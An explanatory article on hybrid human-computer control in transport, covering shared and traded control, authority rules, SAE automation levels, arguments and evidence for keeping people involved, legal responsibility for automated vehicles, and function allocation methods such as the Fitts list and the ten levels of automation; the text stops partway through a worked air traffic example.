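# Hybrid human-computer control in transport

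## What is hybrid control, and what forms does it take?

Hybrid control is any arrangement in which a person and a computer both influence how a vehicle moves. In a car, the driver may steer while cruise control holds the speed. An airline pilot may enter a new altitude and let the autopilot fly the climb. On a ship, the autopilot may hold the course while an officer looks out for other traffic. Designers use the computer mainly because it can respond in a fraction of a second and responds the same way at the end of a night shift as at the start. They keep the person mainly for judgement in situations they did not foresee.

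### Three time scales

How much the human or the computer can contribute depends mainly on how much time the task allows. Steadying a vehicle after a gust or on a patch of ice takes fractions of a second. Manoeuvres such as merging or overtaking take seconds. Choosing a route, or diverting to another airport for a sick passenger, takes minutes.

Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A topology of shared control systems*, divide driving in a similar way. At the strategic level, the driver turns a destination into a series of manoeuvres, such as merging at the next junction. At the tactical level, the driver breaks the merge into smaller steps, such as checking that the adjacent lane is empty, matching its speed and deciding to move over. At the operational level, the driver holds a particular speed or gap by working out how hard to brake or how fast to turn. At the execution level, the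 goal becomes a nerve signal to a muscle or, in the computer's case, a voltage to a motor. Each level sets the goals for the one below it, and information about the road and about progress flows back up. In a skid, this order temporarily reverses, and the route doesn't matter until the driver regains control.

At the shortest scale, a computer's faster reaction can prevent a collision. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary lorry 66 m ahead. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to notice the lorry and press the brake, the car travels 30 × 1.5 = 45 m before it begins to slow. If a computer needs 0.3 seconds, the car travels 9 m. Assuming the brakes slow the car at 8 m/s² in both cases, stopping takes a further 30² / (2 × 8), or about 56 m. The computer therefore stops the car in about 65 m, just short of the lorry. The driver needs about 101 m to stop but has only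 21 m left when braking begins, so the car hits the lorry at roughly 85 km/h.

The same delay hardly matters when the driver has minutes to decide. If the exit that the driver might take is 5 km ahead, the car needs 167 seconds to reach it, so the driver has time to think, ask a passenger and change the plan. Reacting faster would not improve that decision, but knowing that the road beyond the exit is flooded would help a great deal. The braking calculation also assumes that the computer has identified the obstacle correctly. If the computer brakes hard within 0.3 seconds for a drifting plastic bag, it has made a mistake that could cause a collision if another lorry is close behind.

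The seconds in between are harder to assign to either the driver or the computer, because a driver who is following the traffic has enough time to respond, but one who has been looking at a phone often does not.

### Supervising, trading and sharing

Much of the vocabulary of hybrid control comes from underwater robotics. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how the operator's role changes with the degree of automation. One of its main topics is supervisory control, in which the computer runs the vehicle while a person sets goals, watches and steps in.

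That idea was already a decade old, and Abbink and colleagues trace it to a 1967 article by Ferrell and Sheridan on remote robots. The robot needed only to reach some goals without help, while a human supervisor chose each intermediate goal. This suits a slow communication link because the operator sends a goal once and the robot makes quick corrections on the spot, without waiting for a reply to each movement.

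In transport, the standard example is an airline pilot flying with the autopilot engaged. The pilot selects the altitude and heading, and the computer moves the control surfaces. Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983), in *Supervisory Control Systems*, listed aircraft alongside ships, urban rapid transit, chemical plants and nuclear power stations. They considered the supervisor's job demanding because decisions can have very serious consequences, and good performance requires taking in a lot of information quickly and drawing complicated inferences from it.

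Sheridan and Verplank also distinguished two ways a person and a computer can divide a task. The person and computer trade control if they work on the task at different times, and share control if they work on it at the same time. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) still starts from this wording.

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the car in front, is traded control of speed. The driver switches it on, the computer works the accelerator and brake for half an hour, and the driver takes the pedals back before a toll booth. The driver can trigger the exchange by pressing a button, but De Winter and colleagues also mention systems that change mode according to the vehicle's location, or that hand control back when they detect that the driver is distracted. They also count automatic emergency braking as traded control,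 in which the computer takes over the brakes without any request and can override the driver.

Supervisory and traded control overlap a good deal. "Supervisory" describes the person's job while the computer is running the vehicle, and "traded" describes the handing of control back and forth between them. For example, a driver trades control of speed when switching cruise control on or off, and supervises it while it is on.

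The usual example of shared control is a steering wheel that both the driver and the computer turn. A motor applies a gentle torque towards the centre of the lane, which the driver can feel and either follow or resist. Researchers call this haptic shared control ("haptic" means relating to touch). The steering wheel stays directly connected to the road wheels, so the driver can always feel what the car is about to do. Basic versions are already on sale as lane-keeping assistance for drivers who keep their hands on the wheel. The other main form is input mixing, in which the computer combines the driver's command with its own and sends the result to the road wheels. This breaks the physical link, so the car may turn more or less than the driver steers.

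These terms apply to individual tasks, so one car can combine several of them. In an example from De Winter and colleagues, a driver with haptic steering and no other help shares the steering with the computer and controls the speed manually. When the driver switches on adaptive cruise control, steering remains shared and speed control becomes traded. With a haptic accelerator pedal instead of cruise control, the driver and the computer share control of both steering and speed.

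A driver and a computer can share more than the pedals and the steering wheel. Abbink and colleagues suggest a turn-signal lever that becomes stiff when a lane change would be a mistake and moves easily when it would be safe. The driver and the computer would share this tactical decision some seconds before either of them turns the wheel.

### Why a warning is not shared control

Writers on automation often use "shared control" for any system in which the automation is imperfect and a human matters. De Winter and colleagues object that many of these systems are really traded control, with a person monitoring while the computer does the work. Abbink and colleagues proposed a stricter definition, in which the person and the machine must act together in one continuous cycle of perceiving and acting, and the job must be "a dynamic task that either the human or the robot could execute individually",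 at least in ideal conditions.

A lane-departure warning does not meet the first half of the definition. The computer helps monitor the road and sounds a buzzer, but the driver alone decides how to respond and does all the steering.

Some military aircraft have so little natural stability, or even negative stability, that a small disturbance grows unless something corrects it at once. A computer makes these corrections within fractions of a second, faster than any pilot could, while the pilot handles the slower task of deciding where the aircraft goes. This is hybrid control only in the broad sense, because the two work at the same time but on different tasks, and the pilot could not take over the computer's. A driver can keep steering a car if the guiding torque in its steering fails, but an unstable aircraft cannot fly if its stabilising computer fails.

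### Authority

When a driver and an automated system can both control a vehicle, they can disagree about what to do. In *Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes*, Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues give the example of automation that is set to turn right when the driver means to turn left. A compromise between the two could be fatal, since the vehicle may drive straight into whatever both were trying to avoid. A design therefore needs a rule for resolving conflicts, and in particular for deciding who has authority, the right to make the final decision.

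The party that controls a vehicle for most of the time does not necessarily have authority over the other. An autopilot may fly nearly all of a long flight, but the pilot can disconnect it at any moment. An emergency braking system may stay idle for years, but when it acts, it can overrule the driver.

Authority over where the vehicle goes is also separate from authority over who controls it. Baltzer and colleagues built a prototype modelled on a rider and a horse. In tight-rein mode the driver does most of the driving, in loose-rein mode the computer does, and on suitable roads the driver can let go altogether. The driver has the main authority to change modes, either by pressing a button or by gripping the controls more firmly or more loosely. The computer starts a change only when the situation exceeds its abilities, and only towards less automation. If the driver presses the tight-rein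 button with no hands on the controls, the computer warns the driver and holds back the change, because otherwise nobody would be steering.

The right to override a computer is of little use to an operator who has no time to act. For example, a car moving at 30 m/s travels 45 m before a driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds begins to correct the computer's steering.

### The SAE levels for cars

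The usual scale for automation in cars comes from SAE International, an engineering society that writes technical standards. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). An older ten-level scale is more common in research on other machines.

At Level 1 the system either steers or controls the speed, and at Level 2 (partial automation) it does both. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association, says a Level 2 driver must supervise the system whenever it is on and be ready to take control at any time, with or without a warning.

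From Level 3 upwards, the car has an automated driving system (ADS), which performs the whole driving task while it is switched on. A Level 3 system still needs a person ready to take over. According to the table of roles in *Level of Driving Automation*, a guide by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, the system must prompt that person to intervene, in good time, when it is about to leave the conditions it can handle or has a relevant fault. It must also disengage immediately if the driver requests it. A Level 4 system does not need a person ready to take over within its set conditions. If it cannot safely continue, it brings the car to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition. A Level 5 system is not limited to set conditions.

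The SAE levels describe who drives and do not measure safety. SAE defines them by the role each party is designed to have, regardless of what that party does in practice. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is negligent but still counts as the driver. Two Level 2 systems may differ widely in how well they hold a lane, and a Level 4 car is not necessarily safer than a Level 2 car with an attentive driver. A level also applies to the feature in use, so one car can pass through several levels on a single trip.

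SAE leaves emergency braking, stability control, warnings and the brief nudge that some cars give at the edge of the lane out of its scale, because they intervene only for a moment or merely inform, and the driver's role stays the same. A Level 0 car may therefore contain a computer that can overrule its driver. Railways have a comparable scale, the grades of automation, and aviation has one too. Ponsard, Massonet and Dallons compared both with SAE's levels and noted that even the fully manual level generally includes some protective systems.

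### Six designs compared

The main designs in cars, aircraft and trains differ in who acts, who monitors and who has final authority. In one design, remote assistance, a distant person gives a driverless vehicle information or advice without steering it. In another, the reduced crew, one pilot does the work of two for some or all of a flight, with more help from automation. The table shows the typical arrangement for each design, and individual products differ from it.

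| Design | Who acts | Who watches | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised car (Level 2) | Computer steers and controls speed | Driver, all the time | Driver |
| Automatic override | Driver; computer for brief moments | Driver, with the computer checking for one kind of danger | Computer, while it intervenes |
| Shared steering | Driver and computer together | Both | Driver, by pushing harder than the motor |
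| Remote assistance | Computer | Computer; remote person when called | Computer, over the vehicle's movement |
| Reduced crew | One pilot and the autopilot | The pilot and the computer | Pilot, unless incapacitated |
| No driver | Computer | Computer, sometimes with a control room | Computer, though staff may be able to order a stop |

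## Why keep a person involved in controlling a vehicle?

Supporters of hybrid control give four main reasons for keeping a person involved, though critics have a serious reply to each. A person can handle events that the designers did not foresee, and can catch hazards that the computer misses. Some driving decisions depend on norms or values, and many people would rather leave those to a human. And when a vehicle hurts someone, somebody has to be held responsible.

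### Events that nobody programmed for

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 flying as US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese about two minutes after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport. Both engines lost almost all their thrust while the aircraft was below 3,000 feet. Airbus had written its checklist for double engine failure for use at cruising altitude, where a crew has far more time, and the pilots completed only part of it. The captain judged that he could not reach a runway and landed on the Hudson River three and a half minutes after the collision. All 155 people on board survived.

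The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that ditching gave them the best chance. In its simulator tests, some pilots reached LaGuardia by turning back at once. A pilot who first waited 35 seconds, to allow time for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, did not reach it. A computer that decided instantly might have reached the runway, but only if its programmers had anticipated the situation.

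Sometimes the unforeseen event is a fault in the computer. In August 2005, a software error let the flight computers of a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 use readings from an accelerometer already known to be faulty, and the aircraft went out of control for a time off Western Australia. The manuals had no specific instructions for this, so the pilots had to work out a response from their own knowledge.

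Both flights appear in the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), a review by US regulators, airlines, manufacturers and pilots. The review also used audits of ordinary flights by trained observers in the cockpit. Crews faced an aircraft malfunction on 20% of these flights and bad weather on almost 60%. Only one in ten went as the pilots had originally entered it into the flight computer.

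The NASA study *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) argues that aviation records errors in great detail but hardly records successful corrections. Pilots and air traffic controllers rarely report these corrections, partly because they regard coping with routine disturbances as just part of the job.

Holbrook and colleagues describe the malfunctions behind the 20% figure as "requiring flight crew intervention", but the working group counted them as threats that crews had to manage, and did not estimate how many of the flights would otherwise have crashed. It also noted that engineers understand most failures well and cover them with backup equipment or written procedures. If a pilot can deal with a failure by following a checklist, an engineer can probably program a computer to follow it too.

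The argument is stronger for failures that have no checklist. Some of the working group's interviewees thought these were becoming more common, because manufacturers cannot test every combination of faults in tightly connected systems. But a crew may not find a solution either. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) examined five accidents, including Flight 1549 and Qantas Flight 32, whose crew landed an Airbus A380 safely in 2010 after an engine burst. It found that experienced crews made well-timed and well-reasoned decisions, and that time pressure could make a crew's response worse. The cases also included Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in each of which a sensor failed, the crew lost control and everyone on board died. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) picked these cases as useful examples, so they can't show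 how often crews succeed.

### Counting the mistakes as well

The case for keeping people involved must account for their mistakes as well as their rescues. More than 60% of the accident reports that the working group reviewed identified a manual flying error as a factor. Some estimates put the share of aviation accidents involving human error as high as 80%, and some planners take this as a reason to remove the pilot. In a 2016 proposal for air taxis, Uber argued that making them fully autonomous as soon as possible would be the safest way to operate them.

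Holbrook and Null (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, object that the 80% figure covers only flights that ended in accidents. Holbrook and colleagues put the chance of a fatal accident on a commercial jet at 2 in 10 million flights. If the 80% figure holds for fatal accidents, human error contributes to about 1.6 of them in every 10 million flights. Crews deal with malfunctions on 2 million of those flights. Most of those malfunctions would probably have ended harmlessly anyway, but if one in a million would have ended in a fatal crash without the crew, pilots prevent 2 fatal accidents, slightly more than they help to cause. Nobody has measured that proportion, so the 80% figure is not enough to determine whether flying would be safer without pilots.

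For cars, the equivalent figure is 94%, according to *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a two-page memo from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007 and normally assigned each crash one "critical reason", often the last failure in the chain of events that led to it. When the results were scaled up to the whole country, the critical reason lay with the driver in 94% of crashes, with the vehicle in 2% and with the environment, such as an icy road, in 2%. Of the drivers' failures, 41% were in recognition, such as not paying attention, and 33% were bad decisions, such as driving too fast for the conditions. Poor control of the car accounted for 11%, and sleep and similar causes for 7%.

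NHTSA warned in the memo that a critical reason is not the cause of a crash and does not assign fault. Suppose a driver misses a warning sign hidden by an overgrown hedge, takes a wet bend too fast and crashes. The critical reason is the driver's speed, but trimming the hedge or resurfacing the bend might also have prevented the crash.

According to Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, state agencies and the US Department of Transportation began to repeat the figure without the warning, claiming that 94% of serious crashes happened "due to human error". One Maine resident cited the memo to state legislators as evidence against vehicle safety inspections, although the investigators had looked only at the outside of the vehicles and could easily have missed worn parts inside. Jennifer Homendy, chair of the NTSB, publicly criticised the figure, and NHTSA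 removed it from its materials in January 2022, as Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022) reported.

The 94% figure doesn't show how many crashes a computer would prevent, because it leaves out the crashes that drivers avoided and the new mistakes that a computer might make. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tried to estimate the number from more than 5,000 crashes in police records. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) reports that automated cars would prevent only about a third of crashes if they drive too much like people. IIHS assumed that the cars would prevent crashes due purely to a failure of perception (24% of the total) and crashes in which the driver was incapacitated (10%), according to the AASHTO Journal's *Study: Autonomous Programming Key to Crash Reduction*.

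A consortium of self-driving companies and researchers replied that the figure from the same data rose to 72% when crashes from speeding and breaking traffic laws were included (Fudzilla, *Self driving cars will only stop a third of US crashes*). The gap between 34% and 72% comes largely from an assumption about how manufacturers will set up the car. A computer prevents speeding crashes only if it keeps to the speed limit rather than driving as fast as its owner likes. Both figures are projections from 2020, and driverless cars' crash records since then are better evidence.

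### Two chances to spot a hazard

A person might make a vehicle safer even if the computer is the better driver, because the two together can catch more mistakes than the computer alone. Airlines use the same principle when they have two pilots check each other's work.

A person can make a vehicle's control system more reliable even if they miss more hazards than the computer does. Suppose the computer misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and the person misses 1 in 100. If their errors are independent, so that a miss by one doesn't affect the chance of a miss by the other, both miss 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 hazard in 100,000. Together they miss a hundredth as many hazards as the computer alone.

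Without the assumption of independence, the formula becomes:

P(both miss) = P(computer misses) × P(person misses, given that the computer has missed)

The result depends almost entirely on the last term. Out of a million hazards, the computer misses 1,000, and the table shows how many of those the person also misses.

| Share of the computer's misses that the person also misses | Hazards that both miss, per million | Rate |
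|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 500 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100% (the person adds nothing) | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Suppose that, out of a million hazards, a computer misses 1,000 and a person misses 10,000, or 1 in 100. If their misses are independent, they will both miss about 10. If the person instead misses half of what the computer misses, they will both miss 500, which is 50 times as many as in the independent case and half as many as the computer misses alone. The person's average miss rate would not reveal this, because the other 9,500 misses could be spread among the 999,000 hazards that the computer handled correctly.

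The person and the computer are likely to make errors at the same time. Fog and low sun make a pedestrian harder to see for both a driver and a camera. In an aircraft, the pilots and the autopilot may depend on the same sensor. The working group noted that a failed sensor can produce a series of confusing indications in the cockpit and lead the pilots to respond wrongly. In cars, the driver may also have stopped paying attention because the computer nearly always copes, so the computer's reliability can make the driver miss more hazards.

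A person and a computer can also miss the same hazard less often than chance would predict, because they tend to find different things difficult. A computer may fail to recognise a horse-drawn carriage or a person in a dinosaur costume, which any attentive driver would recognise at once. If the computer missed 1 hazard in 1,000 and the person missed only 1 in 1,000 of those, both would miss just 1 hazard in a million. This is the best case for using a person as a safeguard. But an engineer could also get some of that variety, without the problem of human boredom, by adding a second computer with a different type of sensor, such as radar alongside cameras.

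The calculation also leaves out the failures that a person can cause. In the earlier case, the person catches half of the computer's 1,000 misses and so prevents 500 failures. Suppose the same person also wrongly overrides the computer in 1 of every 1,000 hazards that it was handling well, and each time turns a safe outcome into a dangerous one. That adds 999 failures, for a total of 1,499 per million hazards, compared with 1,000 for the computer alone. A person therefore improves safety only if they prevent more failures than they cause.

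### When a rule needs judgement

When a delivery van blocks a lane on a road with a solid centre line, a human driver will usually wait a moment, check that nothing is coming and drive round it. An automated car that never crosses solid lines may stay behind the van until it leaves. A police officer waving traffic through a red light creates a similar problem, because the driver has to recognise the officer's authority, understand the gesture and ignore the red light.

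One reason to keep a person involved is that computers have been worse than people at perceiving some things, though they have improved. In a discussion at a US government transport research centre, reported in Volpe's *Expert Panel Explores Implications of Human-Machine Interactions* (2012), Daniel Serfaty argued that automation was far from an equal team member because computers could not adjust to visual communication. In 2019, Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis, published a video of one of its cars following an officer's hand signals at a junction where the traffic lights had failed.

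Better cameras won't settle how far a car should bend a rule, or how much risk it may impose on a cyclist to save its passengers ten seconds. These are value judgements, but that doesn't mean somebody in the vehicle has to make them. At the same panel, Thomas Sheridan, whose early work on supervisory control shaped the field, said that humans would have to judge when automation was good enough. Helman (2023) similarly argues in *Why humans, not robots, will be the secret to the future* that people will have to decide how self-driving cars should balance legality, safety and mobility, but that they will do it by programming the cars.

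Britain's Highway Code already covers the case of the van. It allows a driver to cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if this is necessary and the road is clear, and a programmer can build in that exception. Deciding in advance also lets officials publish the rule, debate it and correct it, and every car then applies it in the same way. A driver may decide in a hurry or out of impatience, and nobody can review that choice beforehand.

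However, no set of exceptions will cover everything, and words such as "necessary" still need interpreting. Germany's Road Traffic Act, which parliament amended in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas, leaves the remaining cases to a person. If a vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop in a minimal risk condition and propose a manoeuvre to a "technical supervisor", who decides whether to allow it. The vehicle must still refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people. In the same Act, parliament settled in advance the much harder question of what a vehicle must do when it cannot avoid all harm. It must put human life first, and it may not rank people by their personal characteristics.

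The German procedure works because the vehicle can stop and wait for an answer. When the vehicle must choose within half a second, a supervisor cannot decide in time and a driver at the wheel would barely have time to think, so the value judgement has to be built into the software.

### Someone to answer for the outcome

Keeping a person in charge gives victims, insurers and the police somebody to hold to account, because a person can pay damages, lose a licence or go to prison and a computer cannot. Helman considers human input crucial to accountability for this reason. The threat of these penalties also gives the person a strong motive to be careful.

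A person who shares control of a vehicle with a computer may be held responsible for things they could not control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

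Elish objects to designs that satisfy the demand for a responsible human by putting a person near the controls, without giving that person the time, information or power to change what happens. Under her argument, operators can still deserve blame. A driver who watches a film at the wheel, for example, has done something wrong whatever the computer was doing.

### Meaningful human control

One standard for how much control is enough is "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for it. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the relevant humans. The tracing condition requires responsibility for that behaviour to be traceable to at least one human. Researchers have since applied these conditions to cars.

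For example, suppose a car slows down outside a school because its designers, the traffic authority and its driver all want children to be safe. It meets the tracking condition even if nobody touches the brake. It would not meet the condition if it slowed only because parked cars happened to confuse its sensors. Now suppose the car cannot detect stationary vehicles. Its engineers assumed the driver would watch for them, but nobody told the driver. That breaks the tracing condition, because no one both understood the weakness and accepted the job of dealing with it.

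By this definition, a driverless vehicle can be under meaningful human control, and a driver who is gripping the wheel may not have it.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in partially automated driving. Twenty-four drivers used a simulator with a virtual reality headset and a motorised steering wheel. The car kept to 50 km/h and helped them steer past slower traffic on a two-lane road with oncoming vehicles. In every automated trial, it steered into the path of a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected the motorcyclist, and the driver had to step in. Half of these trials used shared control of the steering. The other half used traded control, in which the computer gave way once the driver applied more than a light force to the wheel. After each trial, the drivers rated how much control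 they had, how responsible they felt and whether the car had understood their intentions.

The researchers had predicted 15 links between the drivers' behaviour and their ratings, and confirmed one: the harder the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car had understood them. Drivers who reacted later to the failure felt more in control, the opposite of the prediction. Contrary to two other predictions, drivers who took over more often, or who strayed further from the computer's path, did not feel reliably more responsible.

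The drivers' written answers help explain this. One felt less responsible when the computer was steering and they had let go of the wheel. Another felt less responsible when the shared steering seemed to force the car into a manoeuvre. A third accepted responsibility even while not actively in control.

The car in fact followed a recorded path and did not adapt to the driver, as George and colleagues point out. A well-tuned steering wheel can therefore make drivers feel understood by a system that takes no account of their intentions, so their impressions are poor evidence that the tracking condition holds. The sample was also small and fairly uniform. The drivers were students and researchers at one Dutch university, aged 23 to 36, who had heard beforehand that the automation might fail. George and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence for a way of measuring control, rather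 than as general findings about drivers.

### Who the law holds responsible

With partial automation, the person at the wheel is normally still the legal driver, but a court can hold the manufacturer partly liable for a crash. In April 2019, a man was using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, to drive a Model S near Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had been pressing the accelerator, and Tesla argued that he alone was at fault.

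In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, with Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict does not bind other courts, but it shows that a driver's obvious mistake does not automatically clear the company that designed the system.

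Dividing the blame this way requires knowing what the driver and the car each did. In March 2026, the NTSB reported on two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation, and found that overreliance on the automation had contributed to them. It also pointed out that no federal rule requires such systems to record data during a crash, so manufacturers often lack the information they need to report a crash. Without that data, an investigator may have little evidence except the driver's account.

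Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies to cars that the government has authorised as self-driving, meaning they can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring them. The company behind the system becomes the "authorised self-driving entity" and is responsible for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving while the system is in control. That person must still insure the car, and becomes responsible for the driving again if the car asks them to take over and the allotted time runs out. A driver using partial automation does not get this immunity. The government aims to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

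The German Act still requires a human, the technical supervisor, but with narrower duties. The supervisor must be able to switch the vehicle off and approve the manoeuvres it proposes, but need not watch it all the time. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that operates it, is liable for injuries even when it is not at fault, and must take out insurance that also covers the supervisor. This makes the supervisor less likely to become a moral crumple zone, because the cost of a failure falls first on the keeper.

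A ship's master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when not on board, under a new safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled ships. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the code in May 2026. It took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026), and it covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026). The master should be on board if crew or other people are (Infomarine, *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code*), but may otherwise work from a control centre on shore (gCaptain).

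Unlike the British approach, this rule makes clear whom to ask when something goes wrong. But a master on shore has only the information that the sensors and data link provide, and may be unable to intervene if the link fails. gCaptain lists the master's legal role, the duties of remote operators and liability for the computer's decisions among the issues still unresolved. The IMO plans to gather experience with the voluntary code, then adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

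## How should the work be divided between computer and person?

Designers who keep a person involved still have to choose which tasks that person will do, which engineers call function allocation. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, describes three traditional methods. In leftover allocation, designers automate every task they can and give the rest to the operator. In economic allocation, they automate a task only when doing so saves money. In comparison allocation, they assign each task to the person or the machine, whichever does it better.

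The leftover and economic methods can produce a strange job. A metro driver might spend a whole shift closing doors and waiting for breakdowns because engineers could automate everything else. Comparison allocation at least starts from what people do well, though researchers have argued about it for more than 70 years.

### The Fitts list

The best-known comparison of people and machines comes from a plan for a future air traffic control system. *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system* (Fitts and nine co-authors, 1951) listed six things that people seemed to do better than the machines of the day, and five that the machines seemed to do better. The first list included the "ability to improvise and use flexible procedures" and the "ability to exercise judgment". The second included the "ability to perform repetitive, routine tasks" and a faster response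 to control signals.

A designer who follows the Fitts list to the letter gives each task to the computer or the person, whichever does it better. In an air traffic control centre, the computer would calculate when two aircraft will reach the same point, and the controller would decide which of them should give way if one is short of fuel.

Some entries on the list are out of date. Fitts and his co-authors rated people above machines at storing large amounts of information for long periods, which even a cheap computer now does better. They acknowledged that this could happen, writing that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do. They also doubted that people could watch a complex machine and take over when it broke down.

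De Winter and Dodou (2011) recount in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that in 1963 Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts in the list but rejected comparing people with machines. He considered the two complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible. To compare them, a designer must describe human work in terms that suit a machine, such as speed or accuracy. But once engineers can describe a task that precisely, they can usually build a machine that does it better, so the method keeps removing the person. Fitts had noticed the same problem a year earlier, and by then he was calling his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

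Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, object that automating a task changes the work that remains. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) An autopilot that levels off at a chosen altitude relieves the pilot of that manoeuvre, but the pilot now has to enter the right altitude, check which mode the autopilot is in and notice if the aircraft climbs too far. These tasks are new, so a comparison made before the automation was introduced would not have included them. They would rather ask how to make people and automation work well together.

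De Winter and Dodou think the list has lasted because it works as a scientific theory, even if it is a poor guide to design. They judge it by whether its assumptions are plausible, whether its explanation fits what is known, and whether it is understandable, simple, accurate about existing systems and applicable to new ones. Their best evidence is that designers of aircraft, robots and cars tend to automate routine work and leave diagnosis and planning to people. They also complain that engineers can never use the critics' alternatives to decide whether to automate a particular function, and that the more mathematical methods apply only to narrow cases and often haven't been used outside the laboratory.

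This explains the list's popularity, but it is weaker evidence that the list's advice is good. Engineers may automate routine tasks because those are the easiest to automate, which is leftover allocation. The list would then describe their choices accurately even if those choices were bad.

### Ten levels of automation

A designer using the Fitts list gives each task to either the person or the machine. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on undersea robots instead described ten ways to divide a decision between the two. These became the older ten-level scale mentioned alongside the SAE levels.

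| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
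| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

One step on this scale can matter a lot. Inagaki imagines a car whose computer helps keep it in its lane. The computer works out from the forces on the steering wheel that the driver has stopped taking part, and decides that the driver should steer again. At level 4 it tells the driver that they seem bored, but a sleepy driver may not react. At level 5 it offers to hand over, but has to keep steering if it gets no reply. At level 6 it announces that it will hand over in a few seconds unless the driver refuses. At level 7 it stops steering and then tells the driver, which could alarm a driver who was not ready. At level 8 it stops steering without telling the driver, who may find out only when the car drifts towards the edge of the lane.

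A higher level therefore gives the computer more authority, but doesn't necessarily give the driver more help. In this example, the computer uses that authority to make the driver do more of the work.

The scale also concentrates on decisions. A computer that tracked every aircraft and predicted where each would be in ten minutes would still be at level 1 in the table if the controller made every decision.

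### A separate level for each stage

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Designers can then set a different level of automation for each stage, as in a tool that helps air traffic controllers detect conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft that will come too close.

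Suppose two airliners are flying at the same altitude, one east and the other north, each at 480 knots (8 nautical miles a minute). The eastbound aircraft is 80 miles from the point where their paths cross, and the northbound one is 84 miles from it. The controller has to keep them at least 5 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, which are typical minimums for cruising flight under radar.

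**Gathering information.** The computer collects radar positions, flight plans and wind forecasts. Designers can automate nearly all of this collection, but they must choose whether the screen shows every aircraft or hides those the computer classifies as irrelevant. Hiding them makes the screen easier to read, but the controller can't notice a mistake about an aircraft that isn't shown.

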